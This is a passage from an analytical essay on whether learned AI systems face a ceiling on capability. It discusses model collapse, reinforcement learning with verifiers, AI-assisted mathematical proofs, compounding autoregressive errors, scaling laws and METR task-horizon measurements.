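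The inequality doesn't account for the work of finding what the data contain. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) illustrates this with a list of n entries, of which exactly one is a 1 and the rest are 0. With 1,024 entries, the list contains 10 bits of information about the position of the 1. A learner with time to check only half the entries gets 5.5 bits on average. It has an even chance of finding the 1 and getting all 10 bits; otherwise it rules out 512 positions and gets one bit. With more time, it would learn more from the same list.

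They also ran an experiment in which programs saw 16 binary digits and had to predict the next 64. Methods that searched a set of 11,250 possible rules predicted better as their search budget grew, and the best reached 75 per cent accuracy. A small transformer trained only on the 16 digits reached 54 per cent, barely better than guessing. The comparison favoured the search methods, because the set included the right rule. Still, the data stayed the same, so their improvement came entirely from more computation.

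Kepler discovered from Tycho Brahe's measurements that Mars moves in an ellipse, which Brahe himself hadn't found. Pure mathematics is a more extreme case. Its standard axioms fit on a page, and the theorems that follow from them add no information in the sense of the inequality. Human mathematicians still make discoveries by proving those theorems, so it is possible to discover something by processing what one already has.

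The inequality does limit what a system can learn about the world from fixed data. Such a system can't settle a question in physics if no existing measurement bears on it. But nobody has shown that humans have already found most of what existing data contain, and an AI system that can run experiments or browse the web does not have fixed data.

### When models train on their own output

In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported that language models degrade when each generation trains on text produced by the one before, an effect called model collapse. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture led to a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes the effect mainly to a gradual loss of information about the real data.

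Zenil and colleagues give a formal account. Let Q be the distribution of the old model's outputs and R that of its successor. If the successor trains only to predict the old model's outputs, its average error is

H(Q) + D(Q‖R).

The first term is fixed. The second measures how far R differs from Q and is zero only when they are the same. The best possible successor under this training objective is therefore an exact copy of Q, so the objective does not favor improving on Q.

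In practice each generation trains on only a finite sample, which makes things worse. In a simplified case, the next model is the list of frequencies in N outputs of the last one. A rare word missing from one sample has a frequency of zero in the next model, so it never reappears. The chance that two random outputs differ, a simple measure of diversity, shrinks on average by a fraction 1/N per generation. If N is 100, about 37 per cent of the diversity remains after 100 generations and less than 1 per cent after 500.

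All this assumes that nothing from outside corrects the process. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse does not occur when developers add synthetic data to the real data instead of replacing the real data. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is unavoidable when synthetic data completely replaces real data, at least in a simple statistical model, but adds that even 1 per cent of real data changes the outcome.

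Zenil and colleagues show that error can disappear even as the share of outside data shrinks towards zero. Suppose the share is 1/2 in the first generation, then 1/3, 1/4 and so on. After 99 generations, only 1 per cent of the original error remains, and it keeps shrinking. If the shares fall faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the original error never goes away. For the error to disappear, the sum of the shares must grow without limit.

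One experiment tested the role of outside evidence with 48 hidden rules, each of which generated a string of binary digits. A program saw eight digits and then added one more in each of 14 rounds. When it added its own predictions, its final accuracy on later digits was 54 per cent. Accuracy rose to 99 per cent when it instead received correct digits at random positions, and to 100 per cent when it could request the digits it was least sure of. In all three conditions, the program's hypothesis fitted everything it had accepted as evidence, so that fit could not show whether the program was improving.

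Zenil and colleagues conclude that a closed loop of models imitating models would not produce an intelligence explosion. That seems right. But they do not claim that learned systems in general face this limit. They say that a neural network that builds hypotheses and tests them against independent evidence would meet their requirements. The phrase "without symbolic model synthesis" in their subtitle, which states the condition under which the singularity is not near, sounds stricter, but they define it by what a system does and not by how its developers build it.

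### A signal that no teacher supplied

The outside signal need not be human data. DeepMind's 2017 program AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone, without any human games. It learned by playing against itself. A neural network suggested promising moves and estimated who was winning, and a search looked ahead from those suggestions to choose a better move. Training then adjusted the network to predict both the moves the search had chosen and the final result, and the improved network made the next search stronger. AlphaZero surpassed Stockfish, which was then one of the strongest chess programs and already far stronger than any human.

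AlphaZero learned almost entirely from its own output without collapsing, because the rules determined who had won each game. Humans wrote the rules, but no human had to know which moves were good. The rules already implied everything the program learned about chess, so AlphaZero is also an example of computation making information usable.

Proof checkers and test suites can provide feedback in mathematics and programming, as game results do in chess. But every game a chess program plays against itself ends in a win or a draw, while a model attempting a very hard theorem may fail every time and learn nothing from the failures. Whether verifiers can take language models beyond their human data therefore depends on whether training can reach solutions that a pretrained model would practically never produce.

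### New abilities or sharper old ones?

Since 2025, researchers have disputed whether reinforcement learning with a verifier gives a model new abilities or only makes it use its existing ones more reliably. If it only improves reliability, human data could still set the ceiling, and the verifier would just help the model get closer to it.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

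For example, suppose a base model, which has had only pretraining, solves problem A in 5 per cent of attempts and problem B in 1 per cent. Reinforcement learning raises its success rate on A to 90 per cent but lowers its rate on B to zero. With one attempt at each problem, the average success rate rises from 3 to 45 per cent. But with 256 attempts at each, the base model almost certainly solves A and has a 92 per cent chance of solving B, for an average of 96 per cent. The trained model solves only A, so its average is 50 per cent.

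Yue and colleagues found this kind of reversal in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the base model's answers to 25 of the hardest school-level problems it had solved and found correct reasoning for 24. They concluded that the base model limits what current reinforcement learning methods can achieve. Training on worked solutions from a stronger model, however, did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

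In one sense the base model trivially limits what further training can produce, because a language model gives every possible text some probability above zero. A proof of any provable theorem is "already in" the base model, as it is in a machine that types at random. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their claim to realistic numbers of attempts. But when attempts are limited, improving existing abilities can create new ones. If a solution takes 50 steps and the model gets each right half the time, it succeeds about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. Raising the success rate per step to 99 per cent lets it succeed 61 per cent of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning produces new capabilities in much this way.

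Another reply is that most experiments stop too early. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) cites a finding that researchers often end training after a few hundred steps, before a model has had time to explore. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), 2,000 extra steps after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30 to 41 per cent. But the same paper also supports Yue and colleagues. A small model got 29 school-level problems right only after reinforcement learning, yet its base model could solve all of them within 64 attempts.

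Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether models learn to combine skills. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, they taught a model invented operations on strings of letters. Reinforcement learning on pairs of operations then taught it to handle longer chains and pairs it had not practised, but ordinary next-word training on the same data did not. Reinforcement learning on single operations was not enough either, so the practice problems have to require combination. *OMEGA* (2025) reports a similar failure in more realistic mathematics, where practice on greatest common divisors and on polynomial roots did not improve performance on problems that needed both.

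*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) provides the clearest case of a new ability. The researchers trained a transformer from scratch on a game of rewriting strings, with rules such as "ae" may become "c" and "bc" may become "a". The model had to reduce long strings to a single letter within a length limit, and the harder problems were too long to solve by applying one rule at a time. At the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of the 32 problems in 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only the correct final letter, the model reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts.

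Because the researchers wrote the rules, they could check every step. The model learned valid shortcuts, such as going straight from "bae" to "a", and reused them on later problems. A second model, trained only on its own successful answers, also tried many shortcuts, but most were invalid. A model that learns by copying successful answers also copies any bad steps in them, while reinforcement learning discourages steps that are more common in failures. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect in Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, when it simplified logic circuits.

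Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, saw no new strategies emerge. They taught copies of a small model to solve disguised arithmetic problems by working forwards from the start, backwards from the result, or either way. After reinforcement learning on longer problems, the model that knew both methods got at least 95 per cent right, because it had learned when to use each. The models that knew only one method levelled off at about 60 and 50 per cent and never discovered the other. The two experiments are compatible. A model can apparently turn steps it already takes into a shortcut, but it may not find a method that those steps don't lead to.

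The drop in pass@k is also weak evidence of a ceiling. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that training usually samples about eight answers per problem. If one of the eight is right, the model would almost certainly solve the problem in 256 attempts, since at that success rate the chance of failing every time is (7/8)²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻¹⁵. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it does make the model's answers less varied, which can make it fail other problems. When the researchers trained only on problems where all eight answers had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks.

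The dispute was unresolved in late 2026. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) cites evidence that the internal features a model uses for reasoning already exist in the base model, and that later training teaches it when to use them. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found real gains only on tasks slightly harder than those the model had mastered. The experiments suggest that training often sharpens abilities the model already has, and that it adds new ones under the right conditions. Those new abilities are enough to refute the claim that training with a verifier can never take a model beyond its base model. But nearly all of the models tested were small, and none of the tasks was new to humans.

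### The mathematics of 2026

Open problems in mathematics are a more direct test, because a model can't copy a solution that nobody has written. In February 2026, the First Proof challenge gave AI systems ten research questions whose answers were unlikely to be in their training data. The systems solved more than half, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Johnson (2026) reported in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* that seven of ten problems received a passing grade across four systems in a second round in June. Between the two rounds, an OpenAI model found a counterexample to Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane.

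As late as August, AI had only a modest effect on famous problems. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) checked five well-known lists of open problems and counted three that AI had helped to solve that year. The large increase came in the autumn.

One of its results concerned the exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers by the school method takes about n³ operations. In the late 1960s Volker Strassen found a method with an exponent of about 2.81, and later work lowered the exponent to about 2.37. In October, OpenAI published an AI-generated method with an exponent of 9/4. For n = 1,000, ignoring constant factors, this method takes about 5.6 million operations instead of a billion. On 24 November OpenAI published a proof that no method can have a lower exponent, so ω is exactly 9/4.

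Aaronson (2026) recalls in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that colleagues often told him with extreme confidence that ω was 2. A system that could only converge on majority opinion would presumably have agreed with them. Aaronson was even more surprised that AI could prove any lower bound above 2, because he had not expected this to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, released four days before the proof about ω, is a less pure test because a mathematician took part. Levent Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". But no one, including Alpöge, had proved the hypothesis without Claude.

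Individual successes could reflect luck or selective reporting. When OpenAI announced solutions to ten long-standing problems in August, for less than $2,000 each, Willison (2026) noted in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that the company had not disclosed how many other problems it had tried without success. A count over a fixed list is therefore better evidence. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, LessWrong, December 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during the wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when no year had more than four.

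These results refute the argument in its simple form, because the systems proved the Riemann hypothesis and that ω is 9/4 although their training data contained neither proof. The results don't show that imitation alone can go so far, since developers also train such systems with verifiers and let them make many attempts. The argument could still hold for systems that only imitate, but it would not apply to the systems people actually build.

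### Is it all recombination?

Someone could still argue for a ceiling by saying that AI systems only recombine ideas that humans had already written down. To test this claim, we need to work out what we would expect to see if it were true.

If AI solved problems by searching through many known constructions until one happened to work, it should do best at finding counterexamples. A counterexample can be a single object, and checking it may take only a short calculation. But in djbinder's count, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. AI should also prove few lower bounds, because these require an argument that covers every possible algorithm. Yet AI proved both the bound on ω and the separation of VP from VNP.

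The evidence fits much better if recombination means building new arguments from existing theory. The Riemann proof, for example, relies heavily on known number theory. Another example is the proof of the 2009 Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which implies that quantum computers have no large advantage on yes-or-no questions about random data. A startup called Physical Superintelligence obtained the proof with an internal Claude model. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, reports that human experts had already understood the proof and that four of them had written an exposition of it. He thinks humans would very likely have found a proof themselves given some more years.

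Human mathematicians also work by recombining known ideas, and this doesn't imply a low ceiling. There are about eight trillion ways to choose five techniques from 1,000, even before deciding how to put them together. Finding the few combinations that prove something important is a large part of mathematical talent. Recombining old ideas can produce new ones, and a system that did this much better than the best humans in every field would be superintelligent.

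### Fields without a quick verifier

Mathematics is unusually favourable to AI because Lean can check a proof mechanically, however strange the proof is. Many other fields have no comparable check. A drug trial takes years, a government may never find out whether another policy would have worked better, and no program can determine whether a novel is good.

Developers can use a second model as the judge, but its verdict may not be independent. When Zenil and colleagues compared how 26 language models predicted digits, the models' departures from an ideal predictor were more alike within a family of models (a correlation of 0.47) than between families (0.29). They call this finding exploratory. If it holds more widely, a judge may reward mistakes that it shares with the model it is judging.

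Skills from mathematics might carry over to fields without verifiers. Yuan and colleagues found that skill at combining operations transferred to a different task once the model knew that task's basic operations, but both tasks were artificial. Transfer from proofs to medicine or diplomacy would be a much bigger step, and the mathematical results of 2026 provide no direct evidence about it.

Still, the lack of a quick verifier also hinders human experts. Doctors and diplomats learn from outcomes that are slow, few and hard to interpret. An AI system could learn from many more of these outcomes than one person sees in a career. Slow feedback could therefore delay superintelligence in such fields for a long time, but it is no reason to expect progress to stop at the level of the best humans.

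## Whether errors and costs grow too fast

Even a system with no ceiling on what it can learn could fail at long tasks if its mistakes piled up faster than it could correct them. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and former chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks language models have this problem because of how they produce text. The physicists Peter Coveney and Sauro Succi accept that larger models make fewer errors, but calculate that making errors rare would take an absurd amount of resources.

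### LeCun's argument

Language models are autoregressive, which means that they produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Let e be the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. If each token carries this risk independently, and an answer that has gone wrong can never recover, then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

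(1 − e)ⁿ.

With e = 0.01 and n = 1,000, the probability of success is about 0.00004, or one in 23,000. Halving e only doubles the length at which the model succeeds half the time, from about 69 tokens to about 138. LeCun grants that training can reduce e but says "one simply cannot eliminate the problem entirely", in a thread reproduced on the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("autoregressive LLMs inevitably err").

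PPC Land reports that LeCun's seminar slides called autoregressive language models "doomed" and presented his own Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture as the way forward. That architecture is also a learned system, so LeCun doesn't intend his argument as a case against learned systems in general. Even if he is right, the argument applies only to one way of producing output.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, points out that the argument's algebra is correct but its conclusion depends on whether real errors are independent and unrecoverable. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, reports that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. Fridman asked whether a model might drift back towards the truth. A model with a chain of thought can do this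 by writing down a wrong estimate, detecting the error and revising it.

Most tokens also carry little risk, because many wordings express the same idea. If only 20 of the 1,000 tokens affect whether the answer is right, and each of those goes wrong 1 per cent of the time, the answer is right 82 per cent of the time.

The argument is also hard to reconcile with human intelligence. A person who made an unrecoverable slip in 1 per cent of steps would almost never get a thousand-step calculation right either. People do get such calculations right, because they reread their work and correct their mistakes.

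### Adding a checker

Suppose a perfectly reliable verifier checks the work every 100 steps, and the system redoes any block that fails. Each block succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so it takes about 2.7 attempts on average. Ten blocks therefore take about 2,700 steps on average. A system that could check only the finished product would need about 23 million, because it would have to start over after every failure.

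In general, with a check every b steps, the expected number of steps is

n / (1 − e)ᵇ.

The exponent is now the length of a block, which stays the same as the task gets longer, so the total number of steps executed grows in proportion to n. Checking every 10 steps would reduce the total for the original task to about 1,100 steps, not counting the checks themselves.

An unreliable checker changes this. If it sometimes rejects good work, the damage is modest. Rejecting a fifth of the correct blocks raises the number of steps from about 2,700 to 3,400. Accepting bad work is much worse, because the error stays in the result and the chance that the whole result is correct again declines exponentially. The table shows this chance, still with e = 0.01 and a check every 100 steps.

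| Share of bad blocks the checker accepts | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 84% | 18% |
| 10% | 20% | about 1 in 9 million |
| 50% | 0.2% | effectively 0 |
| 100% (no checker) | 0.004% | effectively 0 |

Two checkers that each miss a tenth of the bad blocks can together do as well as one that misses a hundredth, but only if they miss mostly different ones. If they miss the same blocks, the second adds nothing. This matters in practice when one language model checks another, since Zenil and colleagues found signs that related models make similar errors.

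Retrying also assumes the system sometimes gets the block right. If a block requires an idea the system never has, a perfect checker will reject every attempt.

Lean is a nearly ideal checker for mathematics. In November 2026, the Lean community used it to certify the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis. If every line had carried an independent and unrecoverable risk of error, that risk would have had to be below about one in 25 million for the proof to have a 50% chance of being correct. It is much more plausible that Claude made many mistakes along the way and that Lean rejected them.

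### The price of a smaller error

Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, start from scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the performance of models of different sizes. They write the error as

ε = (N/N_c)^(−α),

where N is the amount of some resource (parameters, data or computation), N_c is a constant and α is the scaling exponent. To divide the error by r, a developer has to multiply N by r^(1/α). The exponents that OpenAI researchers published in 2020 were about 0.075 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.05 for computation.

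With a generous exponent α of 0.1, cutting the error to a tenth takes 10¹⁰ times the resources. With the exponent for computation, it takes 10²⁰ times. Coveney and Succi compare this with Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates quantities by random sampling. Its exponent is 1/2, so the same improvement takes 100 times the resources, which scientists already consider a lot.

On these figures, even halving the error would take 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much computation. If a training run cost $100 million and the price rose in proportion, the improved model would cost about $100 trillion, roughly the world's annual economic output.

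The "wall" in Coveney and Succi's title is the point at which reducing the error further would take more resources than anyone could supply. They don't claim that models have hit a wall in the strict sense, where more resources would make the error larger, because the exponents are still positive.

The argument is weakest where it treats loss as the approximation error ε. Loss is the quantity that the scaling laws describe, and in pretraining it measures how badly a model predicts the next token. Coveney and Succi concede that it is only a "pseudo-metric" and that slightly mispredicting a word often has no consequences. A small change in loss can also accompany a large change in ability. By their exponent, increasing a model's size from 6 to 175 billion parameters should reduce loss by only about 22 per cent, but the increase raised accuracy on three-digit addition from 1 to 80 per cent.

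Some critics also objected that part of the loss can never disappear. Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026), in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, call this part the pedestal and write

L(N) = L₀ + (L₁ − L₀)N^(−α),

where L₀ is the pedestal and L₁ is the loss at N = 1. The exponent is now about 1/3, from a well-known set of experiments called Chinchilla. Suppose L₁ is 1 and the pedestal is 0.1. Raising N from a million to a billion reduces the total loss from 0.109 to 0.1009, only about 7 per cent. Succi and colleagues conclude that returns are poor with or without a pedestal.

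But the part of the loss above the pedestal fell tenfold in this example, from 0.009 to 0.0009. For text, much of the pedestal presumably comes from the unpredictability of language itself. Nobody can be certain whether a stranger's next sentence will begin with "but" or "however", and failing to guess doesn't show a lack of intelligence. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, similarly derives a ceiling on reliability for every task that involves generating output. Part of the shortfall comes from missing context, which a user could supply, and the rest from ambiguity in the task. A human given the same instructions would face the same ceiling.

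Succi and colleagues come closest to a structural argument when they cite a theory that predicts the exponent α from the data. In this theory, α is about 4/d, where d is the number of independent directions in which the data vary. They put d at around 100 for language models, which gives α = 0.04. Halving the loss would then take 2²⁵, or about 34 million, times the resources. If the theory is right, the small exponents come from the data rather than from how developers trained particular models. But the theory describes what happens when a network fits a fixed kind of data more and more closely.

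Developers can also make a system more reliable without scaling it. Suppose a model fails 10 per cent of the time, its failures are independent, and a verifier catches all of them. Allowing one retry reduces the failure rate to 1 per cent and takes 1.1 attempts on average. By the scaling formula with α = 0.1, the same tenfold improvement would take ten billion times the resources. Retrying has this advantage only where a good verifier exists, but the example shows that the resources one method needs are not a lower bound for all methods. A structural limit on learned systems would have to cover every way of training, checking and combining them, and nobody has derived such a bound.

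Coveney and Succi say their article considers only language models, not reasoning models or agents, although they think agents built from such models are highly unlikely to escape the problem. Yet they also describe a productive way forward, in which a language model proposes steps and other components evaluate them. Their example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that generates variants of a program and keeps the ones that score well. Retries can make this kind of system reliable with little extra computation.

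### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which many readers took as proof that reasoning models break down on long problems. They tested models on four puzzles whose difficulty they could adjust. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In River Crossing, pairs of people cross in a small boat under rules about who may be together. The other two puzzles involved jumping checkers past each other and rearranging stacks of blocks.

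Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on easy puzzles, but reasoning models did better on moderately hard ones. Beyond some level of difficulty, both failed completely. As the reasoning models approached this point, they wrote shorter chains of thought, although they had room for longer ones. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped.

LeCun's formula would predict a sudden collapse on this puzzle. A tower of k disks needs 2ᵏ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the solution's length, and one illegal move counts as failure. At an error rate of 1 per cent per move, a model would solve five disks 73 per cent of the time, seven disks 28 per cent, eight disks 8 per cent and ten disks almost never. A constant error rate can therefore produce such a curve without a separate breakdown in reasoning.

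The formula fits the comparison between puzzles much less well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the reasoning models, almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that the model had seen few examples of River Crossing in training. If so, it failed because the puzzle was unfamiliar rather than because the solution was long.

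Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed an AI model as co-author. He pointed out that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, so the models had been marked wrong for not solving impossible puzzles. He also objected that long solutions did not fit within the output limit. Tower of Hanoi with fifteen disks takes 32,767 moves, and at even five tokens per move the list would be more than twice the 64,000 tokens allowed. When he asked for a short program to print the moves, several models wrote a correct one.

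The output limit doesn't explain every failure, because the models also failed with ten disks, where the solution easily fits within the limit. In July 2025 Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated both experiments. Their models still had trouble with Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they could solve it in stages. But they easily solved River Crossing with more than 100 pairs when given only solvable versions.

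Elliot Meyerson and colleagues surpassed these scores in November 2025, when they reported an error-free solution for 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used a small language model and gave it the strategy, as Shojaee and colleagues had done in one of their tests. But they asked for only one move at a time, sampled several answers for each and accepted a move once it led the alternatives by enough votes. The result shows that the earlier collapse depended on how the researchers had organised the work, but not that the model could have discovered the strategy on its own.

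A February 2026 survey of reasoning failures is more cautious than the headlines about such work. It expresses doubt that more data and larger models alone will fix the failures, but co-author Peiyang Song told Live Science, in the article *'Not how you build a digital mind'*, that neural networks are "clearly part of the AGI picture".

### How long a task can AI complete?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures performance on longer and more realistic work. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the time a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model would complete half the time. It does not measure how long an agent can keep running. METR estimates the horizon by testing the model on a collection of mostly software tasks and fitting a curve that relates its success rate to human time.

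According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and stood at around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January she had expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought that forecast was much too conservative.

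Later values are less certain. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. One reason is that METR (2026) had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. In November, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also state in the title of METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

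If LeCun's formula were exactly right, the horizon would double each time e halved. As he says, e would never reach zero, but repeated halving would eventually make a task of any fixed length feasible. METR's 2025 paper also attributes the growth in the horizon mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, whereas the formula assumes that recovering from a mistake is impossible.

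The pattern of failures is further evidence against independent errors. METR normally runs each task six times. It found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take humans 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If failures came from random slips at a constant rate per minute of human work, only about 3 to 7 per cent of these tasks should produce six identical results. Most failures therefore seem to come from particular tasks that the model can't do.

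Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Accumulating errors should have made the 30-minute tasks clearly harder, unless human time is a poor guide to the number of steps an AI system takes.

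### Twelve minutes or 27 hours?

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that horizons on real work are far shorter than these benchmarks suggest. He uses data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google, and takes the horizon to be the length of task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time. He compares the internal horizons with METR-style horizons, which he estimates from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combination of many benchmarks. For the same models, the benchmark estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

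The difference is even larger for the best models available on 1 September 2026. Naam's benchmark estimate for them is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes. He adds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than popular forecasts implied.

OpenAI's description sounds very different. In September, the company announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Naam's data came from OpenAI's November follow-up, also called *Research acceleration* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents now complete 46 per cent of research tasks that take two to four hours, but fail at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks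 for inference software, which runs trained models.

Both sets of figures can be right, because they describe different work. METR chooses self-contained tasks with clear instructions and results that a program can score, and it acknowledges that agents do worse on messier tasks. Its human times come from people who are new to the project. Someone who knows the code might finish an eight-hour METR task in an hour or two, and using that person's time would give a much shorter horizon for the same ability. Some of the gap may also come from converting an index of many benchmarks into hours.

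The 80 per cent threshold matters too. If 15 per cent of a company's tasks were impossible as stated, an agent would have to complete 94 per cent of the others to reach it. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections he has received. Even a few impossible tasks could make the horizon very short without showing much about how well the agent handles long tasks.

Naam's figures are a good reason to distrust forecasts that apply benchmark horizons to whole jobs, but they are poor evidence for LeCun's argument. If an agent succeeded on 80 per cent of 12-minute tasks and errors accumulated at a constant rate, it would succeed on a three-hour task with probability 0.8¹⁵, or about 3.5 per cent. OpenAI's figure for tasks of two to four hours is 46 per cent. The 80 and 46 per cent figures may not come from exactly the same mix of tasks, but 46 per cent is so far above 3.5 per cent that it suggests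 agents fail at some short tasks for reasons unrelated to length.

Poor judgement is a likely reason. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments, a task that need not be long. There is no quick way to check such work during training, so this weakness might last longer than the weakness at long tasks.

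A better test of the error argument would use tasks made up of equally difficult parts, each of which an agent completes 95 per cent of the time. If errors are independent and unrecoverable, the success rate should fall to 60 per cent for tasks with 10 parts, 36 per cent for 20 and 13 per cent for 40. The argument would gain support if agents followed this curve even when they could test and revise their work, and if the same tasks succeeded in some runs and failed in others. These results would suggest a lasting ceiling only if the error rate also stopped falling from one generation of models to the next, while people with the same tools continued to outperform agents on the longest tasks.

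## Whether growth must produce new abilities

The arguments so far were meant to show that learned systems cannot become superintelligent. The opposite claim is that they must, because enough growth in capability always brings new kinds of cognition. The evidence for this comes mostly from language models, which have improved predictably with size and have repeatedly gained abilities that smaller models lacked.

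### Prediction error falls smoothly

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −ln p, which is 0.69 when p is 50 per cent and 2.3 when p is 10 per cent. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) measured the average loss of transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. The loss fell as a power law with model size, with the amount of data and with computation. With enough data and training, doubling the parameters reduced the loss by about 5 per cent. The network's proportions, such as its depth relative to its width, had little effect on the loss.

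Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula that combines size and data:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which Succi and colleagues called the pedestal. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third as the data grow. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the published constants fitted the data badly, partly because the fitting program had stopped too early. Their own estimates are E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366.

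With these constants, DeepMind's Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, should have a loss of about 2.00. Hoffmann's team trained Chinchilla with a similar amount of computation, but with a quarter of the parameters and nearly five times the tokens. It should have a loss of about 1.97. This means the typical probability that the model gives to the correct token rises only from 13.5 to 13.9 per cent. Yet Chinchilla scored 67.5 per cent on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, over 7 points more than Gopher.

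A model's loss is a poor guide to particular abilities because it is an average over every token. Suppose a skill matters for one token in 100,000, and the probability a model gives the right token in those cases rises from 1 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. The model has mastered the skill, but its average loss has fallen by only about 0.00005, a drop that slightly better prediction of commas could also produce.

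The formula is also only a summary of past measurements. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that more flexible statistical methods fit the same data better. Even if the formula holds far beyond the measured range, it predicts only that loss will keep falling towards E, not what the models will be able to do when loss is close to E.

### Abilities that appeared suddenly

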